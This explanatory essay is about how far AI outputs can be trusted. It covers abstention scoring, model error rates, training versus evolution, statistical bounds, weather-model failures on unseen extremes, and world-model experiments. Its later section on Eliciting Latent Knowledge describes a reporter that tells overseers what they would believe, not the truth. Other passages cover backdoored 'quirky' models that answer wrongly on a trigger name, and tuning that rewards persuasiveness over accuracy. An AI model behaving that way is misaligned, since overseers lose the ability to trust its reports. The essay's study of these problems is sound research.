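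One experiment tested a remedy on small open models by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and partial credit for "I don't know". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting, with a credit of 0.8, cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the problems. At best, about two-thirds of its remaining answers were right, compared with about a fifth without the credit. That is a large improvement, but still below 80%, the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile when "I don't know" earns 0.8.

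Training a model to answer only when it is likely to be right is harder than the formula suggests, at least for models of this size. Even with the right reward, standard training methods could produce a model that declined every problem. Early in training the model solves few problems, so abstaining earns more reward than trying, and once it stops trying it has no successes to learn from. In a maze task with an easy exit as the safe option, the program stopped using the exit when the credit for it was 0.1, and used only the exit at every tested credit of 0.3 or more. Arora and colleagues kept the model from always abstaining by giving successes more weight the rarer they were.

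### How often are current models wrong?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models, all released in 2025, on the SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and compares its answers, and the user gets an answer only if the two agree. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point or so.

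| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with precaution | Wrong, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy, twelve points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4. But it declined a third of the questions, and it scores higher than both if each wrong answer loses a point. The precaution cut each model's errors by at least a third but also made each model less accurate, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

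These error rates don't represent everyday use, because people mostly ask chatbots about better-known things. One of the questions, for example, was in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

Figures for newer models are less dependable. The website Live in the Future reports "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on another factual test, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Each rate is probably the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. It can't be the share of all answers that were wrong, because GPT-5.5 reportedly got 57% of the questions right. If this reading is correct, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined only 6%. If the figures are right, models with similar overall abilities differ greatly in how readily they guess.

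Kalai and colleagues ran the SimpleQA questions again and told the four models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of three points, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so a user who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one would have been better off with no answers to these questions.

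## How does training differ from biological selection, and what follows for reliability?

Training has produced chatbots that guess the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. Several writers argue that training is the same kind of process as evolution, which gave chimpanzees eyes they can rely on without testing. If these writers are right, a well-trained model might seem to deserve the trust we give to eyes.

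### Reinforcement learning as blind variation

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the form of training closest to biological selection. A model writes perhaps sixteen answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks each one, and training makes answers like the successful ones more probable. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this is a genuine case of Campbell's blind variation and selective retention. It also argues that models can do more than recombine pieces of their training text or fall back on its most common answers. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, has solved several problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. The paper credits knowledge gained this way to the system, not to the people who wrote the training text.

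However, the answers are not very blind. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, argued that selection explains a change only if any bias in the variation is negligible, and that otherwise the bias explains it. She was writing about human creativity, but language models are an even clearer case. Suppose a problem has a million possible answers, and a model that has read a lot of mathematics gives the right one 10% of the time. Sixteen attempts will include a right answer with a probability of 81%. For sixteen blind guesses, the probability is about 1 in 60,000, so most of the model's success comes from what it learned before the checker saw any answers.

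Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, measured how much information affects a model's ideas. They asked five models for ways to tackle 12 scientific tasks, such as planning a spacecraft's route, and collected 112 proposals from each model for each task. Given only a limited description of the task, the models repeated themselves less, and their ideas were less obvious (0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 with the full description). A model given more information about a task searches less blindly. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) avoids this difficulty by referring only to "variation and selection", without the word "blind".

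For reliability, the dispute about credit matters less than when the checker ran. A solution to an Erdős problem counts as one only after mathematicians or a proof checker have accepted it. The answer that a user gets tomorrow is a new variant that has not been checked. A newborn chimpanzee's eyes are untested too, but they are nearly the same as eyes that served its ancestors well. An answer to a new problem may be much less similar to the answers that passed.

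### Evolution in a world of text

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), extend the comparison to text prediction. In their essay, the possible parameter settings are the population, the training text is the environment, and settings with lower prediction error are selected. They use this to explain how models acquire grammar that nobody teaches them. Dutch speakers can shorten "dat is" (that is) to "das" in "das goed" (that's good), but not at the end of "ik weet wat dat is" (I know what that is). Settings that predict "das" in the wrong place predict Dutch text badly, so training eliminates them.

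Grammar suits this kind of selection unusually well because it is a fact about how people use language, and the training text is a large sample of that use. The text may be wrong about whether two medicines are safe together, since that depends on what they do in the body. Campbell's condition, that the facts must help to select the belief, therefore holds much better for a model's grammar than for its claims about medicines.

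The essay may itself rely on an unchecked output. It says a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, and the caption of the accompanying chart mentions a question to ChatGPT-5. The estimate almost exactly matches the time needed to read 300 billion words at 200 words a minute without a break. But GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, many of which are only pieces of words, so the true figure is probably some hundreds of years lower. The difference doesn't affect the argument, since either figure is far longer than a human life.

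### Can selection make an answer be about the world?

On the selected-effect account of functions, Joan's belief that a small fox is a cat is a mistake because its function is to indicate cats. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this idea to language models. They argue that a state inside a system is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning has given it a function that involves that thing.

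Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions. A model has had no contact with enriched uranium, but neither have most people, who know about it from what others say and write. It is harder to show that a model has the right function. If its function is only to predict the next token, it can fail only by getting a word wrong, which need not be a mistake about uranium. In preference tuning, however, developers often tell raters to prefer truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model tuned this way has the function of producing factually correct statements, so a false answer is a real misrepresentation.

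Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro deny that language models have states about the world, because such models evolve in a purely predictive environment. Coelho Mollo and Millière come fairly close to this position on models that have only learned to predict text, which they regard as less obvious candidates for having such states. However, they allow that a prompt with worked examples can give such a model a temporary function that involves the world.

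Their argument about tuned models seems to assume too quickly that raters prefer what they are told to prefer. A selected-effect function depends on which effect led to selection. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, tuning raised approval but hardly changed the share of right answers, so it selected for something closer to persuasiveness than to truth. The argument is stronger when a checker compares answers with known solutions.

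Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it has such a function, and give the example of prey that often wrongly register a predator. Even if their argument succeeds, it would show that a chatbot's false answer about two medicines is an error about the medicines, but not how often chatbots make such errors.

### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant compared learning and evolution mathematically. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, supposes that every situation has an ideal response, by which he means the one that benefits the organism most. The organism gains a point when its response matches the ideal and loses one when it doesn't. Let D(x) be how often situation x occurs, f(x) the ideal response and r(x) the actual one, with each response either +1 or −1. Then

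performance = sum over all x of f(x) × r(x) × D(x).

In Valiant's model of evolution, an organism that responds ideally in 75% of situations has a performance of 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. Selection depends only on these totals. Each generation contains a limited number of variants, and those with better totals replace the others. Unlike a learning program, this process can't examine a single situation, find out what the response should have been and adjust for it.

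Some rules can evolve under this restriction. Suppose that a berry is worth eating only if it is red and soft, and that half of all berries are red, half soft, half round and half shiny, independently of one another. An animal that eats only berries that are round and shiny has a performance of 0.25. If a mutation replaces "round" with "red", its performance rises to 0.5. A second mutation that replaces "shiny" with "soft" raises it to 1. Selection can reach the correct rule because each mutation improves performance.

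Suppose that a lamp is controlled by some of 20 switches, and lights when an odd number of those are on. There are about a million possible sets of controlling switches. If every combination of switch positions is equally common, any wrong guess about the set predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, which is a performance of 0. A guess that is wrong about one switch scores the same as one that is wrong about ten, so selection cannot favor guesses that are closer to the right set. A learner that sees individual cases can treat each one as an equation and usually identify the set after little more than 20 cases. Valiant proved that for such rules to evolve, either the number of generations or the population size would have to grow exponentially with the number of switches.

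Vitaly Feldman later proved a converse, that anything learnable using only the overall agreement between guesses and the target can also evolve. Feldman and Valiant conclude that evolution is a constrained form of learning, and remark that attempts to find extra power in it have not succeeded. Evolution's impressive results are therefore no reason to think it must be a better way of acquiring knowledge, though the usual training of neural networks may not find every pattern that evolution would miss.

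Training a network also resembles mutation and selection more than it appears to. One could train a network by repeatedly making a tiny random change to all the weights, keeping it if the score improves and undoing it otherwise. The parts of these changes that don't affect the score are as likely to go one way as the opposite way, so they cancel out over many attempts. On average, the weights move in the direction that improves the score fastest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates that direction instead of finding it by trial and error. Stephen Whitelam and colleagues derived a correspondence of this kind for neural networks in 2021, for the case where mutations are small. With a million weights, only about a thousandth of a typical random change lies in the useful direction, so calculating the direction saves a great many attempts.

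If mutation and gradient descent can follow the same path, neither is inherently better at reaching the truth. Any difference in reliability must come from how the systems are scored and under what conditions.

| | Natural selection | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| What selects | Survival and reproduction | A score, usually on recorded cases |
| Who pays for an error | Mostly the animal that makes it | Mostly the user |
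| Change during use | Populations keep evolving, and many animals learn | Usually none in the parameters |
| Conditions of selection | The lives of ancestors | The developers' data and tasks |
| Feedback during action | Constant, through the senses | Only if the product supplies it |
| Variety | Many different individuals | Many copies of a few models |

### A score instead of consequences

A wall stops any animal that walks into it, whether or not people have described the wall correctly, but the receipt app is scored only against totals that people typed. If they left out the service charge on restaurant bills, a version of the app that reads the bills correctly will score worse than one that repeats the omission.

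Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out another contrast. In machine learning, engineers supply the reward and training maximises it. An organism has to keep its temperature, acidity and food supply within survivable limits more than it has to maximise them. This difference can make trained systems more or less reliable than evolved ones. Eyes need only be good enough for survival, whereas training can keep improving accuracy as long as a better score means more true answers. But training also keeps exploiting any flaw in the score, as it did with the programs that passed two simple tests and failed the rest.

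Dog breeding lies somewhere between natural selection and training. Breeders choose what to select for, as developers do, and those who selected pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

### Who pays for a mistake

An animal that misjudges a cliff may die, and then it can't pass on its way of judging cliffs. When ChatGPT invented court decisions, the judge fined the lawyers who cited them. Developers lose customers and reputation over such cases, but the model changes only if they decide to change it.

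Selecting by score rather than by consequences affects which errors remain. Suppose two versions of the receipt app each read 1,000 receipts. The first misreads 30 of them by 50p each, a total of £15, and the second misreads 20 by £100 each, a total of £2,000. A score that counts right answers favours the second, with 98% against 97%, while selection by consequences would favour the first. A user who knows only that a model is 98% accurate therefore can't tell whether its errors are trivial or serious.

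Training also has an advantage over selection. Selection can favour animals that react to hundreds of false alarms to avoid missing one predator, but a score that treats all errors alike does not favour false alarms in this way. Developers can also give more weight to the errors they consider more serious.

### Frozen parameters

Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that such a system can still be an agent, since its past learning still explains what it does. For users, it matters more that the model no longer learns anything lasting from its mistakes. It can take account of a correction within one conversation, but the next user gets the same parameters.

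An individual organism's genes are also fixed. A New England fruit tree cannot change its inherited rules during a late frost; only later generations can differ. Animals that learn have an advantage because they can change their behaviour after one bad experience.

Freezing makes testing easier, though. The accountant's 97% still applies next month because the app hasn't changed. If the app kept learning from whatever people photographed, her figure would start to go out of date as soon as she calculated it.

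### Conditions of selection and use

A forest chimpanzee uses its eyes in surroundings much like its ancestors'. But a chatbot's developers may train it on problems with one clear answer, while its users ask about a badly described symptom or a medicine released after its training text ends. Learned systems often perform worse when cases differ from those in training, and experiments have measured how much worse.

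A trained system can suit its environment better than an evolved one does. If a firm's suppliers never change their tills, an app that reads their receipts may be better matched to its work than a bird is to a city full of glass.

### Feedback during action

Butlin distinguishes two kinds of training by the feedback the system receives. In supervised learning, the system produces an output and then receives the correct one, and its output does not affect the next input. The receipt app learned this way, and Butlin regards text prediction as very similar. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward and then faces a new situation that its action helped bring about.

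Feedback of this second sort could teach the app to ask for a better photograph. Suppose that guessing a total from a blurred picture earns 0.6 points on average. Asking for another picture earns nothing at first but leads to a clear one, which earns 0.9. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action and repeatedly moves it some way in the direction of

reward + γ × value of the best next action − current estimate,

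where γ is a number that makes later rewards count a little less. With γ at 0.95 and an initial estimate of 0, the result for asking is 0 + 0.95 × 0.9 − 0, or 0.855. The estimate climbs towards 0.855, which is more than guessing earns, so the app learns to ask. Supervised training on single pictures would not teach this unless somebody supplied "ask again" as the correct output.

Feedback during training does not replace feedback during use. A chimpanzee reaching for a branch sees its hand approach and corrects the movement, but a chatbot working through a ten-step calculation unaided has only its own earlier steps to rely on. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole calculation is right about 60% of the time. If a program tests each step and 80% of the errors are corrected as a result, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole calculation about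 90%. A coding assistant gets this kind of feedback only if it can run the programs it writes.

### Many copies of one model

Suppose each of 1,000 pharmacists has a 2% chance of being wrong about a certain pair of medicines, independently of the others. About 20 will be wrong, and a patient who asks a second pharmacist will probably discover the mistake. Now suppose 1,000 patients ask copies of the same model, which has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the copies all answer alike. Most likely nobody is misled, but there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 are, and asking another copy will not reveal the mistake. A single answer is equally reliable in both cases, but an error by the model reaches more people and is harder to notice. Different models may also share errors, though to a lesser extent.

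Variety also protects a species, because when conditions change, a few unusual individuals may do well even if most do badly. If every user has the same model, there are no unusual copies to take over.

### What designers can do and evolution cannot

Natural selection can't select directly for truth, and even Valiant's ideal response is only the most beneficial one. Designers can choose cases with known answers and score a system against those answers. For example, they could train a predator detector on noises whose sources people had identified, score it with log loss, and let its users decide separately how likely a predator must be to justify running. An animal's evolved tendency to run combines an estimate of that likelihood with the consequences of fleeing or staying, so nobody can infer the likelihood from its behaviour alone.

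This advantage holds only where someone can find out the truth. Developers can find the correct answer for sums, proofs and typed receipts, but for the app's carbon estimates they had only a table of averages.

Designers can also hold out some cases from training and use them only for testing. Evolution has no equivalent, because every situation that tested an ancestor also helped select its descendants. A fresh set of questions would have shown that the 84% scored by the best of ten equally good models was due to luck.

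Xu and colleagues generated scientific proposals and ran the code for each one to see how well it worked. They then trained a model on 40,733 of the results to predict which proposals were worth running, and tested it on 5,783 others. When the model discarded the half it ranked lowest, it kept 82% of the most useful 5% of proposals. Discarding at random would have kept about 50%. Language models without this training did much worse, even when they were shown four similar proposals and their results. So selection on real outcomes added information that general training had not supplied. However, the test proposals came from the same 12 tasks as the training data, so the 82% is weak evidence of how well the model would do on other tasks.

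Designers can retrain a system when they find a fault, and the repaired version can replace every copy within days, whereas a better eye takes many generations to spread through a population. But retraining can damage what a model already does well. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) compares gradient descent to a single round of selection on random starting weights. No later stage adds new variation to what the network has learned, and a new objective adjusts all the weights at once, with no pressure to preserve old skills.

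In practice, the damage seems smaller than this suggests. Harmon and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found low to moderate forgetting overall when developers trained base models further, and clear gains in mathematics and logic. Larger amounts of extra training gave mixed results for models that had already learned to follow instructions. An overall figure can also hide a large loss on one subject. A developer who retrains the receipt app on handwritten bills should therefore test it again on the supermarket receipts, because the accountant's 97% applies only to the old version.

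## How far does a good record on checked cases carry over to unchecked ones?

Suppose the developers retrain the receipt app on handwritten bills. A firm puts 10,000 such bills through the new version, and its accountant checks a random sample of 300 and finds no mistakes. Her result limits how many of the 9,700 unchecked totals are likely to be wrong.

### Three divided by n

If the app misreads a share p of the bills, the chance that n randomly drawn bills contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an app that misreads 1% of bills, the chance of 300 clean checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean sample would therefore be a surprise if the error rate were 1% or more. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, statisticians usually set the chance of that sample at 5%:

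(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% means that someone who uses this method on many apps will set the limit too low for at most about one in twenty of them. With one error among the 300, the limit would be 4.7/300, or about 1.6%.

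The rule can be applied without knowing how the app works, so it is very useful for systems that nobody fully understands. But it takes many checks when errors have to be rare. A firm would need 3,000 checks without an error to get the limit down to 0.1%, and three million to show that a system errs less than once in a million uses.

### How selection breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the accountant was equally likely to draw any of the 10,000 bills, that she recognises a wrong total when she sees one, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. If she catches only 80% of mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. Clustered errors can raise it more. Suppose her 300 bills came from ten restaurants chosen at random, and the app reads each restaurant's handwriting either always correctly or always wrongly. She has then checked only ten styles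 of handwriting, and the app could still fail on up to 26% of the restaurants.

The most common way to lose the guarantee is to choose which outputs to check rather than drawing them at random. Suppose 8,000 of the bills are clear and 2,000 are faint. The app misreads 0.5% of the clear ones and 10% of the faint ones, or 2.4% overall. A clerk checks 300 clear bills because they are quicker to read. He has a 22% chance of finding no mistakes, and if he then applies the rule to the whole pile, he will conclude that the error rate is below 1%. He could safely check one kind of bill more often than the other if he drew at random within each kind and estimated a separate error rate for each.

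Publishing only selected outputs can mislead people even more. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 unsolved problems, mathematicians find 80 of its answers correct, and the company publishes those 80. A reader who applies the rule to the published answers will conclude that the model is wrong less than 4% of the time, when it was wrong on 92% of the problems. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are also a selected sample, so we can't judge the model's next answer by their quality.

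### When the new cases are different

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on, such as the earlier change from supermarket receipts to handwritten bills. If 5% of next month's bills are in an alphabet that the accountant's sample didn't include, the app could misread every one of them, and its overall error rate could be nearly 6% even though her 300 checks found no errors. To justify a more hopeful estimate, we need evidence about how learned systems behave on unfamiliar cases.

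Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather a few days later. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created a shift between the training and test data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. They prepared five sets of training data from 1979 to 2015 and trained five copies of the network on each. They then tested the 25 networks on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all in Category 5, the strongest class.

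| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All the weather | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Three-quarters of it, with every strong cyclone | About the same |
| Three-quarters of it, with no tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5 | Far too weak |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific, or none in the North Atlantic | In that region, much better than with no strong cyclones anywhere |

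The second row shows that the networks in the third row did not fail merely because they had less data. Those networks also erred in a dangerous direction, forecasting storms that were too weak, and nothing in their output indicated the error. A cyclone is stronger the lower the air pressure at its centre, and the researchers had removed all tropical weather with a pressure below 988 hectopascals from the training data. In the networks' forecasts, the pressure fell more slowly near that value and hardly ever went below 980, while in the real storms it fell below 970. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken.

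The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others at predicting global weather, the paths of cyclones and the strength of weaker cyclones. However many of these tests the networks passed, the results would not have warned a forecaster about the problem with Category 5 storms.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. A network trained without strong cyclones from the Western Pacific could still forecast them there to some extent, because it had learned from those in other oceans. For three of the 13 test storms in that region, it did about as well as a network trained on all the data. But networks trained without strong tropical cyclones from any ocean were not helped by the many storms from cooler latitudes in their training data, even though those storms had equally low pressures. Storms at cooler latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and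 cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released as water vapour condenses. A good record seems to carry over to new places when the same process is at work there, and not merely when one measurement is in the familiar range.

### Later tests of weather models

FourCastNet is an early model, and training 25 copies of a newer one would cost a great deal, so later researchers have mostly tested finished models on unusual weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some location broke the record in the training data, including about 163,000 heat records in 2020 alone. The study compared three leading learned models with the main European forecasting model, which calculates the weather from physical equations. The learned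 models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at nearly every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

Two learned models forecast a storm over Dubai in April 2024 that was heavier than any in their training data for that area, apparently by learning from storms elsewhere. It brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, where the most in the training data was 33. The two models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute the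 successes to similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, many of which had brought as much rain or more. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. This fits the result for cyclones in different oceans, though the evidence is less direct, because the researchers adjusted existing models instead of training new ones without the similar storms.

The newest models are better at cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. The best of them, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. WeatherNext Cyclones, whose developers added a database of historical cyclones to its training data, also forecasts strength well.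 According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of path, strength and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 were as good as those leading operational models made a day or more later. Neither test removed strong storms from the training data, so the results don't show whether the newer models can forecast a storm stronger than any they trained on.

A good average can also hide failures on a rare kind of storm, even one of ordinary strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

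### Puzzles that only look familiar

A forecaster can notice when a storm is beyond the usual range, but a question in conversation can look almost exactly like a familiar one and need a different answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first choice was right only one time in three. In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version with glass doors, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was.

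In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe a new variation of the Monty Hall problem that they tried in April 2025, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 chatbots they asked recommended switching boxes. The ten people whose replies they kept all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one.

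The contrast between the human and chatbot replies is less stark than it looks. The question never says what the contestant wants, so switching is the right advice for anyone who still wants the car. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. Ten of the 20 chatbots were versions of ChatGPT or Gemini, so the 20 replies are hardly independent. GPT-4o made clearer mistakes on two simpler questions that Collins and Thorne take from Nikhil Anand. It gave a dead cat shut in a box with a radioactive isotope a 50% chance of being alive, as in the famous thought experiment about a living cat. When asked how a farmer could take one goat across a river, it planned several crossings, as in the old puzzle with a wolf and a cabbage.

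Collins and Thorne think that chatbots later solved the glass-door version because people had written about it, not because the models reason better. Their paper contains some evidence against this. Collins made up a version in which the goats soil the ground on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which he and Thorne admit they can't explain. They also predict that chatbots will soon solve the apocalypse puzzle, since it is now in print. The puzzle is therefore a poor test of later models, which could get the correct answer from the paper. Testing whether a current model can handle altered questions requires new ones.

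### Does good prediction show that a system has learned how things are?

A good record would carry over much further if the system had learned what produces its cases, and not only patterns that happen to hold in them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses as well as falling apples, tides and comets. Researchers use the term "world model" for a system's representation of how its surroundings work, though they disagree about how much such a model must contain.

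Some philosophers doubt that a system trained only on text could have knowledge of the world. Gomes and Shyam (2024) reply in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that people also get a lot of their knowledge from words, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue about uranium. Gomes and Shyam claim only that predicting words doesn't rule out knowledge of the world. Finding out whether a particular system has acquired any takes experiments.

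The best-known experiment uses Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They also trained a second program, called a probe, which succeeded in working out from the model's internal activity which discs were on which squares. When the researchers changed that activity to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. So the model had acquired information about the board and used it to predict moves.

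A theorem goes further for systems that pursue goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many goals, each consisting of up to n steps. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe its choices can recover an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result, with an error of at most

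√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. We could let a robot choose between opening the door more than k times in 50 presses and opening it k times or fewer. If it usually picks the more likely goal, we can estimate how often the button works from the value of k at which its choice switches.

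With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for a result that happens half the time and at most 0.021 for one that happens 1% of the time. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so a capable agent may have learned nothing about the rare result. The theorem also does not cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of that kind need not reveal any information about these probabilities.

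The original theorem applies to a finite world that the agent can fully observe and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their world. However, the theorem helps little in deciding whether to trust an agent on a new task. Its proof needs success on only a small set of goals. That success establishes that the agent's choices contain information about its world, but not that the agent will use the information to pursue a different goal.

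Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reuse in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network of the type used in language models on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law, since the force bends the orbit. But its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were nonsense and differed between groups of solar systems.

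They also tested Othello models. They labelled each board position 0 or 1 at random, trained a model on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A model that relied on the board would do this, and would also distinguish between different positions. The models relied more on which moves were legal next, which is all they needed for their original task. This is compatible with Li's result, because a probe can show that a model has information about the board, but the model may still generalise from something else when it learns a new task.

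The orbit model's failure may have come from the way its input positions were encoded. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Without one, it could not work out distances, which the force of gravity depends on. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the positions and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and they found that it represented forces, as Newton did.

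Training on prediction can produce a world model, but accurate predictions don't show which one. Two networks could both predict undisturbed orbits very well, one by continuing the ellipse through all of a planet's earlier positions and the other by working from the last few positions and the force. If a collision knocks the planet onto a new path, the first network will go wrong, while the second can recover almost at once. To find out which kind we have, we need a case where the two would give different answers and we can learn which answer is right.

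### Questions that nobody can check

For some questions, no such case is available. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the resulting problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system may have information that the picture doesn't reveal, for instance that a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The developers therefore train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and score its answers on cases where people can check.

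Training could produce a reporter that passes on what the system has worked out, or one that predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe:

| What happens | Reporter that gives the truth | Reporter that gives what a checker would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "There" | "There" |
| A thief takes it and leaves an empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | "Gone" | "There" |

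Only the third case distinguishes them, and if the checkers can't detect the trick, they can't score that case correctly. The two reporters get the same score on everything else. In terms of probability,

odds after the checks = odds before the checks × (chance of this record from a truthful reporter / chance of this record from an imitator).

The two chances are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the developers check 300 answers or three million. The 3/n rule still applies, but only to the kinds of questions people can check.

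Training may favour the imitator. If the checkers are fooled in 10 of 1,000 training cases and mark them wrongly, a truthful reporter will agree with them 990 times and a perfect imitator 1,000 times. Developers could try to counter this by favouring simpler or faster reporters, on the grounds that imitating a person's beliefs takes more work than passing on an answer the system already has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ideas of this sort and for each one found a conceivable case in which it would fail. Their argument shows that a good score can't rule out an imitator, but because they were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, it doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces one.

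Researchers can study part of the problem by training on easy questions and testing on hard ones whose answers they have withheld. The networks in the cyclone experiment failed this kind of test, but language models have done better. Peter Hase and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), tuned models on easy questions, such as school science, and found that they often did about as well on hard questions as models tuned on hard ones. Alex Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then trained a probe on the models' internal activity for easy questions without Bob. On harder questions with Bob, the probe could usually recover the right answers, though less reliably than on easy ones.

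Earlier training probably explains much of the difference in results. A language model has usually processed university textbooks before anyone tunes it on school science, so the easy questions may only teach it how to present what it already contains. FourCastNet had no strong tropical cyclones in its training data. The language model experiments also used questions that somebody could answer, because the researchers had to score the responses. When nobody knows the answer, the training text can't contain an accepted one, so the cyclones may be the closer comparison. A model might still work out the answer from related material, as GraphCast apparently did with the rain in Dubai, but that forecast could be checked against measured rainfall.

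## Can a system's confidence, or a second model, stand in for an independent check?

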